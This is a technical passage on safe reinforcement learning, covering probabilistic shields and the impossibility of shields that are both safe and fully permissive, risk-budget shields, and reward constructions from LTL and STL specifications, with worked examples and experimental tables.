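If the robot makes one fast move, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is acceptable, but a second raises the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is too high. The relative-risk shield with δ = 0.5 allows both moves, because before each one *fast* has the value 0.19 and *careful* has the value 0.1, and 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. With δ = 0.6 the shield blocks both, although one would be acceptable. No δ allows exactly one, since the values are the same before each move. If there were ten optional fast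 moves instead of two, the shield with δ = 0.5 would still allow them all, and together they would bring the risk to 0.69.

A fixed limit on val(s, a) has the same weakness. A shield that allows every action with a value of at most 0.2 also allows both fast moves, because each has the value 0.19 when the robot makes it. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) still use a shield of this kind in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they estimate the transition probabilities during training. They keep the shield memoryless to make it tractable and note that it therefore ignores the risk already taken.

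Whether the second fast move is acceptable depends on the first, so a shield that enforces a total limit generally needs a memory of the run. Memory is enough in this example, but not in general.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues define a shield very broadly. It is any function that takes the run so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, together with the agent's proposal for the next step, and returns the choice that the agent will carry out. The proposal may be a single action or a distribution over actions. For a risk limit ν, they state two requirements:

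- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded system reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy's own risk is at most ν, the shield never changes any of its choices.

They prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an acyclic five-state MDP in which no shield meets both requirements.

In an example with ν = 0.5, the five states are a start, a left room, a right room, a goal and a crash. From the start, the robot moves at random to one of the two rooms, each with probability 0.5. In each room it can *walk*, which always leads to the goal, or *jump*, which always leads to a crash. A policy that jumps in only one room has a risk of 0.5 and is safe, but jumping in both raises the risk to 1.

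Suppose some shield meets both requirements and the robot follows the policy that jumps in both rooms. When the robot proposes to jump in the left room, the shield either changes the proposal or lets it pass.

1. If the shield changes it, consider the policy that jumps in the left room and walks in the right one. This policy is safe, so the shield must leave it alone. But in the left room its history and its proposal are identical to those of the first policy, so the shield changes its choice as well. This breaks strong permissiveness.
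2. If the shield lets the jump pass, the left room alone contributes a risk of 0.5. The shield must then change the proposal to jump in the right room, or the total would be 1. Now consider the policy that walks in the left room and jumps in the right one. It is safe too, and in the right room the shield cannot distinguish it from the first policy, so the shield changes its choice. This again breaks strong permissiveness.

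Other limits need only a different first step. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2, and let the first step lead to each room with probability x, straight to a crash with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the goal. The risk is ν if the robot jumps in one room and ν + x if it jumps in both, so the same two-case argument applies. For a limit of 1 per cent, the robot enters each room with probability 0.005.

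The difficulty is that a risk limit applies to all possible runs together, while the shield has information about only one of them. When the robot is in the left room, the shield would need information about what the robot would have done in the right one. Absolute shields can meet both requirements without this information because their limit is 0, so a possible crash on the current run breaks the limit whatever happens on the others.

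### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield does not need this information if it makes an assumption about how the agent would have acted in the runs that did not happen. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and the pessimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as unsafely as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total, the incurred risk. Let V(s) be the least possible risk from state s. Let Q(s, d) be the least possible risk if the agent draws its next action from the distribution d and acts as safely as possible afterwards. For a run h that has passed through the states s₀, …, s_t, with choices d₁, …, d_t so far and a proposal d_{t+1}, the incurred risk is

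Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)), summed over k = 0, …, t

where Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the first k steps of the run, given the choices made. Each term is the extra risk of one choice, weighted by the probability of reaching the point where the agent made it. The shield allows the proposal if the sum is at most ν − V(s₀). Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

In the example with three moves, ν is 0.2 and V(s₀) is 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.1. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before the first move to choose between *fast* and *careful*. The least risk is 0.19 after *fast* and 0.1 after *careful*, or 0.145 on average. The coin toss therefore incurs a risk of 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget, so the shield allows it. If the robot instead goes fast for certain, it incurs 0.09. A second fast move would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the budget, so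 the shield blocks it, whereas the relative-risk shield allowed both fast moves.

But the optimistic shield can still fail. Suppose the robot tosses the coin for the first move and then always goes fast on the second. If the first move was *fast*, the second adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405, for a run total of 0.0855. If the first move was *careful*, the second adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a run total of 0.09. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, yet the true risk of this policy is 0.2305. The first move and the two possible second moves together add 0.1305, which exceeds the budget, but each run's total includes only one of the second moves.

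The pessimistic shield adds up how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible policy. It lets the agent choose freely only once this total reaches the worst possible risk minus ν, here 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss would add only 0.0405, so the shield replaces it with *careful*. A careful first move adds 0.081, so the robot may go fast from then on.

Each shield meets one of the strong requirements and a weak form of the other. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, and it ensures that some safe policy could have made the choices on the current run so far. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it intervenes only when some unsafe policy could have made the same choices. In the example with two rooms, the optimistic shield allows both jumps, with a total risk of 1, while the pessimistic shield allows neither.

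### Saturated shields and how to build them

Allowing one of the two jumps would be safe. A shield that does so is saturated, meaning it makes every policy safe and could not allow any more policies without losing this property. There are usually many saturated shields. In the two rooms, one allows a jump only on the left and another only on the right. For every p between 0 and 1, another allows a jump with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. Their general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm.

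They therefore build shields that approach saturation. A program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the actions an agent has proposed in different situations. For each entry, it allows the proposed action in that situation and computes the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits. If this risk exceeds ν, the program removes the action again, so the shield is safe after each entry. The order of the log matters, because an early entry can use up risk that a later, more useful one would need.

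The construction can also run while the agent is operating. The online shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then allows it from the next episode on if the risk limit permits. It must wait until the episode ends because, if it updated after every step, it would allow the jump in whichever room the run entered, left or right. Each of the two updated shields would be safe on its own, but a policy that jumps in both rooms would pass unchanged.

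### What the shields did in tests

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit (15 states), a power-management problem in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent at three risk limits, giving 36 combinations, five of which appear in the table. Each entry shows the remaining risk and, after the slash, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

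| Model, agent, limit | Risk without shield | Absolute | Relative-risk (difference) | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, greedy, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.010 / 79% | 0.009 / 79% |
| Small drone, greedy, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Large drone, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0 / 16% |
| Small drone, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 / 72% | 0.052 / 84% | 0 / 72% | 0.027 / 81% |
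| Corridor, random, 0.1 | 0.733 | 0 / 12% | 0 / 12% | 0.098 / 15% | 0 / 12% |

In the power-management model, each of the greedy agent's choices looked harmless on its own, so the relative-risk shield blocked none of them and left a risk 48 times the limit. The shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved like either no shield or an absolute shield. In a few cases, such as the large drone with the greedy agent, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the safe shields did, but users could not have relied on this in advance.

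The online shield was usually among the most permissive of the safe shields, and only slightly less permissive than one built in advance from a million logged steps. With the random agent on the small drone model, it was no more permissive than an absolute shield, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history exactly. The memoryless shield did better there. It is built the same way but uses only the current state, so one log entry applies to every run that passes through that state. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as an absolute one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the relative-risk shield.

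All four models had a risk-free policy, so the absolute shield was always available as a fallback. The tests therefore do not cover environments where every policy carries some risk, although the theory covers them.

The safe shields need more computing resources than absolute shields. An absolute shield answered 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, including simulation time, while the online shield answered 700 to 1,800. Long episodes slow the online shield down: on the small drone model, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. Absolute shields needed at most about 10 megabytes of memory, while the constructed shields needed up to about 430. Many robots can meet these requirements, but the method also requires exact knowledge of the transition probabilities, at least for the safety-relevant part of the model.

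### Letting the agent budget its risk

The impossibility theorem assumes that the agent proposes only its next choice. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the shield more information by making the agent plan its risk one step ahead. The method adds a number q to the state, the agent's current risk budget, which starts at the permitted risk p. With every action a, the agent must also name a budget q′(s′) for each state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts the action and the budgets if they meet two conditions:

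- q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′
- Σ P(s, a)(s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q, summed over all next states s′

Here β is an inductive upper bound on the least possible risk, such as the 0.26 for the yard, and equals 1 in unsafe states. The first condition rules out new budgets below the least risk that any policy could achieve. The second requires the average of the new budgets to be at most the old budget. If the agent chooses its action at random, the sum on the left is also averaged over the actions. When the agent reaches a next state, the budget for that state becomes the current one.

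In the example with three moves, the robot starts with a risk budget of q = 0.2. If it makes the first move fast, the possible crash uses 0.1 × 1 of this budget. The budget q′ for the second move must then satisfy 0.9 · q′ ≤ 0.1, so it is at most 0.111. A second fast move would need 0.19, so the robot can choose it with a probability of at most about 0.12, which uses up the permitted 0.2. If the robot makes the first move carefully, it keeps the whole budget of 0.2 and can make the second move fast.

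By the safety theorem, every policy whose choices depend only on the current state and budget reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. In a safe state, the risk over zero steps is 0, which is at most the budget q. If the risk over n steps is at most the budget in every state, then the risk over n + 1 steps is at most the average of the budgets the agent named, and the second condition keeps this average at or below q. Because β is inductive, the safest action with the budgets q′ = β meets both conditions, so the agent always has an acceptable option.

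A second theorem shows that if β is exact, the highest-reward policy under the shield is also the best of all policies with a risk of at most p, including those that depend on the whole history. If β is only an upper bound, the achievable reward approaches this optimum as β becomes more precise, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. The learner needs no restriction other than the shield, so any standard algorithm can search for the best policy.

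The agent must output a set of budgets, and the set of acceptable choices changes from state to state. This is difficult in practice because neural networks usually have outputs of a fixed size. The implementation therefore lets the agent output two actions along with its budgets. If the first action fits within the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the program chooses randomly between the two, giving the first as much probability as the budget allows.

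The experiments that compared this shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also show that keeping within the risk budget can lengthen training. On a 20×20 grid with lava, the robot moved in an unintended direction 4 per cent of the time and was allowed a risk of 1 per cent. Without a shield, the learner found the direct route at once. With the shield, it took much longer because it had to discover that this route was too dangerous and that a bridge, or in a second version a detour, led to the same reward. The shielded learner still reached almost the maximum reward in all four grid environments, within 100,000 steps in each.

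The two theorems are consistent with the impossibility result. In the example with two rooms, the robot must divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows which room it will enter. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right and jump only on the left, do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each and jump with probability 0.5. A policy that jumps in both rooms would need a budget of 1 for each, and the shield rejects that assignment at the start. The impossibility proof relied on two policies that looked identical in the left room. Now they have different budgets there, because the robot has already declared what it would have risked in the room it did not enter. The shield leaves any safe policy unchanged if β is exact and the agent declares its true risk for every next state.

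The shields of Heck and colleagues do not require this of the agent. A finished policy that outputs only actions cannot use the budget shield until somebody computes suitable budgets for it. An online shield can supervise such a policy as it is, but it blocks some safe behaviour. For an untrained agent, the budget shield is the better choice if the risk limit is strict and the probabilities are known. A later section covers the version for learned models.

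### Soft shields

Some shields change the probabilities of actions without forbidding any outright. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, describe the safety rules in a probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules and facts with probabilities attached. From sensor readings, the program computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then reweights the agent's policy π:

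π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the average safety of the agent's choices in s, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In their example, a car accelerates with probability 0.5. A sensor indicates an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If we assume that all other actions are safe, the average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 = 0.64, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating to (0.5 × 0.28)/0.64, or about 0.22. The risk of a crash in this step falls from 36 to 16 per cent.

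Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state. This does not limit the total risk over a run, and a risk of 16 per cent per step would soon end in a crash. Their method uses uncertain sensor readings directly, needs no model of the full environment, and lets a neural network learn through the shield by gradient descent. In three simulated environments with noisy sensors, it led to 51 per cent fewer violations than learning without a shield and 25 per cent fewer than a shield that classified each action as safe or unsafe. In a car-racing task, the safe-or-unsafe shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia.

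Looking further ahead reduces violations but quickly increases the computation required. In Pac-Man, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut a normalised count of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but enlarged the compiled program from 116 elements to 8,246. A fourth step brought it to 373,676 elements, which took 27 seconds to evaluate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by applying the same formula to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. A learned function estimates the probability that the agent will complete a manoeuvre safely. On a map with pedestrians and a forbidden zone, the shielded agent committed 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same manoeuvres and 83 per cent fewer than a Lagrangian one. Training the function beforehand almost eliminated violations,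 but its estimates have no proven error bound, so the method cannot guarantee a limit on the risk.

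## Turning a specification into a reward the agent can learn from

A shield keeps an agent from doing harm but gives it no reason to finish its task. The robots in the grid experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues still needed a hand-written reward for completing a tour. A specification can supply this reward as well, and the agent can then learn without a model of the environment. The method has four steps:

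1. A program translates the LTL formula into an automaton.
2. During training, the program updates the automaton after every step of the environment, and the agent observes both the environment's state and the automaton's.
3. The agent receives a reward whenever the automaton visits an accepting state or, in some versions, makes an accepting transition.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, maximises the return.

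The agent therefore learns on the product of the environment and the automaton, but that product does not have to be constructed. As Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL*, tracking the current automaton state is enough.

### When the best return belongs to the wrong policy

A translation is faithful if every policy that maximises the expected return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The obvious translation, a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, is not faithful. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step forever and a 0.5 probability of never making any. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5,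 but with γ = 0.99 the first has an expected return of about 10 and the second 50. A higher γ does not help, because the second policy still collects reward five times as fast on average.

In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed using a Rabin automaton, with a separate reward function for each pair of state sets in its acceptance condition. Each function gives a positive reward in the states to visit infinitely often and a negative reward in those to visit only finitely often. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, at least one of these reward functions leads to such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

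Hahn and colleagues refute this with a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row is red, the other cell in its column is green, and the cell diagonally opposite is forbidden. The robot can *rest*, which keeps it in place, or *go*, which moves it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. The specification is

(F G red ∨ F G green) ∧ G ¬forbidden

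The robot can always complete the task by going once and then resting, because the first move always ends on red or green. The Rabin automaton has one pair for red and one for green. If the designer uses the reward for red and the robot lands on green, resting there brings no positive reward, so it goes again. It then enters the forbidden cell with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. Its chance f of ending on red satisfies f = p + (1 − p)²f, which gives f = 1/(2 − p). With the reward for green, its chance of ending on green is 1/(1 + p). For p = 0.5, both chances are two thirds, so the trained robot fails one time in three.

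### Automata with one guess

Büchi automata avoid the choice between pairs because their acceptance condition is a single set of states that a run must visit infinitely often. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot express formulas such as F G stable, and general nondeterministic ones do not suit MDPs. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata lie between the two. They have an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic final part that contains all of them. A run can jump from the initial part to the final part without reading input, but it can never return.

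Three states are enough for an automaton for F G stable. The automaton can stay in the initial state whatever happens. At any time it may jump to an accepting state, which represents a guess that the system will be stable from then on. It remains there as long as *stable* is true. If *stable* becomes false after the jump, the automaton enters a rejecting state and never leaves it.

In the product, each jump becomes an extra action, so the agent learns when to jump in the same way it learns its other actions. If it jumps too early, it receives no further reward in that episode, but it can guess differently in the next. Every accepted run satisfies the formula, but a bad guess can leave a satisfying run unaccepted, so the probability of acceptance is a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction. The translations that Hahn and colleagues and others use guarantee that, under some policy,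 both probabilities reach the same maximum. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, call automata with this property "good-for-MDPs".

Rabin automata are still useful when the learner estimates the transition probabilities, as the algorithm of Perez and colleagues does, because the learner can then search for accepting end components directly. For learners that work only from rewards, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes turning the Rabin condition into a reward as difficult, if not impossible.

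A Büchi automaton still needs a reward that does not favour making accepting transitions more often. Hahn and colleagues add a final state to the product. Each accepting transition leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the only reward is 1 for arriving. An agent that makes accepting transitions forever arrives with probability 1, however rarely it makes them. An agent that makes only 20 arrives with probability 1 − ζ²⁰, which is 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. The translation is faithful when ζ is above some threshold, and if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

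In practice ζ matters even then. In one test the agent chose between two chains of states. The first had accepting transitions throughout but ended in a part of the model without any, while the second had none until it reached an accepting end component. With a low ζ, an agent in the first chain almost always reached the final state, as it did in the second. After 20,000 episodes Q-learning rated the two chains equally, and a policy that mixed them satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. With a higher ζ, Q-learning identified the second chain as the right one.

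### Two discount factors

The reward for arriving in a final state has no discount, and without one Q-learning can get stuck at values that are too high, just as value iteration from above can. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use two discount factors:

| State of the product | Reward | Discount on everything later |
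|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

A run that is always in accepting states has a return of (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B) = 1, the maximum. If γ were 1, the time between accepting visits would not matter, and every run with infinitely many visits would have a return of 1. But γ must be below 1 for the learning algorithm to converge to a unique solution, so each step between visits slightly lowers the return.

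Suppose a run starts in an accepting state and visits one every ten steps. Its return G consists of the reward for the first visit plus the same return again, discounted once by γ_B and nine times by γ. So G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁹ G, and

G = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁹)

For γ_B = 0.99, this gives a return of about 0.92 if γ is 0.9999 but only about 0.10 if γ is 0.99, even though the run satisfies the formula in both cases. The table gives the return for other intervals with the same γ_B.

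| Steps from one accepting visit to the next | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The gamble from the earlier example has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and otherwise never accepts, so its expected return is 0.5. The agent correctly prefers to accept reliably once every ten steps when γ = 0.9999, but it chooses the gamble when γ = 0.99.

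Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of each state under any policy approaches the probability of satisfaction as γ approaches 1. The proof requires γ_B to approach 1 too, but more slowly, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. One way to meet this condition is to set γ_B = 1 − r and γ = 1 − r² and let r shrink to 0. γ_B has to rise because a run earns reward for accepting visits even if they later stop. If γ_B is 0.99, twenty visits in a row earn 1 − γ_B²⁰, the same 0.18 as before, although a run with only 20 visits violates the formula.

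It follows that some threshold below 1 exists above which every optimal policy also maximises the probability of satisfaction. The designer cannot calculate this threshold without the model. The delivery robot's choice between the short way and the long way shows why. Let u be the probability that the door on the long way is unlocked at each attempt and p the crash risk on the short way. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, it stays in accepting states as long as it never crashes, so its return from then on is 1. Leaving out one factor of γ that both options share, the short way is worth 1 − p and the long way u/(1 − (1 − u)γ). The long way is the correct choice for every p above 0, but the robot prefers it only if γ is high enough:

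| Door unlocked (u) | Crash risk on the short way (p) | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9989 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.9990 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99999 |

The threshold is higher when the better policy takes longer and when the policies' success probabilities are closer together. The time and the success probabilities both depend on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. (The next section explains why this dependence also rules out a general bound on the number of samples.) Choosing the discount factor is therefore difficult for the same reason as choosing the crash penalty in a hand-made reward, where the penalty has to exceed 1/p. The designer can choose a γ very close to 1 to be safe, but rewards then influence decisions tens of thousands of steps earlier, and learning such long-term values is slow.

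Bozkurt and colleagues trained for 100,000 episodes with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In the first task, a robot on a 20-cell grid moved as intended with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. It had to reach one of two kinds of safe cell and stay there, without ever touching an unsafe cell. The shortest route touched an unsafe cell with probability 0.2, but Q-learning found a longer route that satisfies the formula with probability 1. In a second task, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for these rules had 47 states and the product had 940, and the robot learned a different route for each situation.

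### Speed or probability

Other rewards handle the delay between accepting visits differently. Under eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023, each accepting visit reduces the weight of later ones, but the steps in between cost nothing. Jackermeier and Abate derive a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the highest probability of satisfaction:

shortfall ≤ 2 · ln(1/γ) · O

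Here O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that violate the formula. If O is 5, a γ of 0.99 limits the shortfall to about 0.10. Again, the designer would need the model to calculate O. Eventual discounting also doesn't reward the agent for reaching the goal sooner. For the formula F goal, a policy that reaches the goal in ten steps has the same return as one that takes a million.

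Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they value speed. They acknowledge that their best policy may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, so their reward is not strictly faithful. This may be a sensible compromise for a robot that tidies a room, but for a requirement such as G ¬crash it brings back the problem of the short way. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) replaces the discounted sum with the average reward per step, which suits tasks that never end.

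Rewards can also be too rare for the agent to find. If a robot must visit five rooms again and again, an automaton with one accepting state may give a reward only after a complete tour. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses an automaton with several accepting sets, such as one for each room. The agent gets a reward for entering a set that it has not visited recently, so it gets feedback during the tour and gains nothing by staying in one room. The paper shows that this method can learn an optimal policy if γ is sufficiently close to 1.

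### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward with each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. The designer can write the machine by hand or derive it from a formula, and can assign different rewards to different stages of a task. For the delivery robot, a simple machine uses the four automaton states from the first section and gives a reward of 1 for the transition from "loaded" to "delivered".

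Because the learning program has access to the whole machine, it can learn about several machine states from one step. Suppose the robot walks from the hall to the parcel room while the machine is in the state "waiting". The program can work out that the machine would have stayed in "loaded" or "delivered" if it had been in either, and update the values for these cases too. Potential-based shaping can add rewards for progress through the machine without changing the optimal policies.

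A reward machine always makes the reward depend only on the current product state, but this does not guarantee that the reward is faithful. The delivery robot's machine gives no reward after the first delivery, so the robot has no incentive to avoid crashing afterwards. A faithful reward needs a construction such as the one with two discount factors.

### Requirements with margins and deadlines

An LTL formula is either true or false, and time in LTL is measured in steps instead of seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a related language for measured quantities and real time. Its basic statements are inequalities such as *distance* − 2 ≥ 0, and its temporal operators can have time limits. For example, G (alarm → F_[0,30] stopped) means the robot stops within 30 seconds after every alarm.

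STL also has a numerical degree of satisfaction, called robustness. The robustness of an inequality is the value on its left side. Negation changes the sign, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest value over the time in question, and "eventually" the highest. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 2 metres from people. If its closest distance during a run is 2.5 metres, the robustness of that run is 0.5. If its closest distance is 1.7 metres, the robustness is −0.3, and the negative sign indicates a violation.

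Many researchers have used robustness directly as the reward, but this has two problems. First, robustness depends on the whole run, since one close approach an hour earlier can determine its value. The state would have to include enough of the past to calculate it, which becomes impractical for long tasks. Second, the policy with the highest average robustness may not be the one that violates the specification least often. For example, a policy that achieves 2 in half its runs and −1 in the other half averages 0.5 but violates the specification half the time, while a policy that always achieves 0.1 never violates it.

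Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build a reward machine that keeps only the timing information the formula needs. In one of their examples, a vehicle must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within one time unit. Each departure starts a clock. The machine stores a list of running clocks, with weights that sum to 1. The reward at each step is a constant r times the total weight in accepting states.

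To include safety margins, the machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain. At position 3.1 the vehicle is just inside the region, and the machine counts it as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 counts as a departure and is split evenly. A weight of 0.2 goes to a new clock that tracks whether the vehicle returns in time, and the other 0.2 is used to monitor for later departures. The weight in accepting states is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and with r = 0.1 the reward is 0.08. Further inside the region the reward would be 0.1, which encourages the agent to stay away from the edge.

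The method discounts by 1 − r in accepting states and by 1 − r² elsewhere, as in the two-discount scheme. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. Below the maximum, the return gives only a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, which is a weaker guarantee than for LTL. This is because an STL formula may require choices about the future, and nobody knows whether every such formula has a limit-deterministic automaton. The list of clocks has a fixed length, and when it is full, the machine discards new clocks and the agent permanently loses their share of the reward.

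The experiments used five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. Each had to move a measured position above 3 and then below −3, bring it back to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit, and always keep it between −6 and 6. The competing agents received robustness as their reward and tracked the past with either a list of 5, 50 or 500 earlier measurements or a recurrent neural network. Without the 30-step deadline, agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the specification in every test run, and the competitors matched them on only one of the five systems. With the deadline, the competitors did much worse, while agents with the reward machine reached optimal or near-optimal satisfaction rates. However, the agents with the reward machine trained with both discount factors set to 0.99, so the argument that the return reflects the probability of satisfaction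 does not apply to them. The evidence for their performance comes from the test runs, 100 per evaluation.

### Deep networks

Q-learning with a table works for 940 product states but not for the continuous states of a four-legged robot. With neural networks, the main difficulty is that an untrained agent may never reach an accepting state and so never receive a reward. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris and colleagues address this by adding the places the agent must reach next to its observation. A program reads these places from the automaton. The agent can then learn from failures through hindsight experience replay. If it was supposed to reach room A but ended up in room B, the program relabels the attempt as a successful trip to room B.

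Hindsight replay made more difference than anything else they tested. On all tasks except an endless loop, agents completed 91.5 per cent of test runs with it and 12.9 per cent without it. They also compared their method with a reward machine that used extra updates and shaping, on five tasks for each of three simulated robots. The reward machine succeeded in 61 per cent of runs when the simplest robot had to visit two places in any order, and in less than 4 per cent for each of the other 14 combinations of task and robot. The new method succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. It only works for formulas with a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle F G stable.

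The lowest of these figures shows how unreliable training can be. For the simplest robot, on a task with a temporary forbidden region, the average success rate over five training runs with the same formula, reward and algorithm was 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 54.8. These numbers are possible only if three runs produced a policy that succeeded in every test and two produced a policy that failed in every test.

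The methods described so far each train an agent for one formula. Jackermeier and Abate train a single policy that can satisfy formulas it was not trained on. Training uses short sequences of instructions of the form "reach this while avoiding that". Given a new formula, a program builds the limit-deterministic automaton and searches it for every path to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path yields a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The agent follows the sequence with the highest return predicted by its value network, and chooses again when the automaton changes state.

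Looking at whole sequences helps with tasks such as F (blue ∧ F green), where an agent that plans only for the next goal may go to the nearest blue region even if it is far from any green one. It also helps with safety. For (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, the agent should choose yellow if blue regions surround the green one. In tests with discrete and continuous environments, the method outperformed earlier ones in both probability of success and speed.

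If many statements can be true at once, lists of acceptable situations become long. With ten statements, the condition "a and not c" covers 256 combinations. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the network the short formula a ∧ ¬c instead of the list. An agent that has learned to achieve a and b separately can use this knowledge for a ∧ b. The network also takes later goals into account, which matters when, for example, one way of achieving the current goal leads into a room that locks behind the agent. By contrast, *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) attributes the difficulty of new tasks mainly to the many combinations of basic statements, not to the structure of the formula. Its agent considers only the next goal, yet it generalised to complex new formulas substantially better than the methods it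 was compared with.

### Refining a specification that is too coarse

A specification can be correct but give the agent too little guidance to learn from. Suppose a robot must pass through a middle area before reaching a goal, and part of that area is a pit it cannot escape. A robot that enters the pit has completed the first half of its task but can never reach the goal. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes AutoSpec, a program that looks for such problems in the agent's training runs and tightens the specification.

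AutoSpec works with specifications built from subtasks of the form "reach this region while staying in that one", joined by "then" and "or". Each specification corresponds to a graph whose edges are the subtasks. If the agent's success rate on an edge is too low, the program tries up to four changes in order. The first shrinks the target region or the permitted region to exclude places where runs failed. The second adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs. The third restricts the starting region to places from which runs succeeded, and the fourth adds a detour through another region in the graph.

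Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This holds even if the program draws a region badly, because it only adds requirements to the original ones. The refined task may, however, be harder than necessary. The program may also fail to find a useful refinement when one exists, and no method can avoid this in general because the problem is undecidable.

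| Problem in the test | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target region contains a trap | Shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
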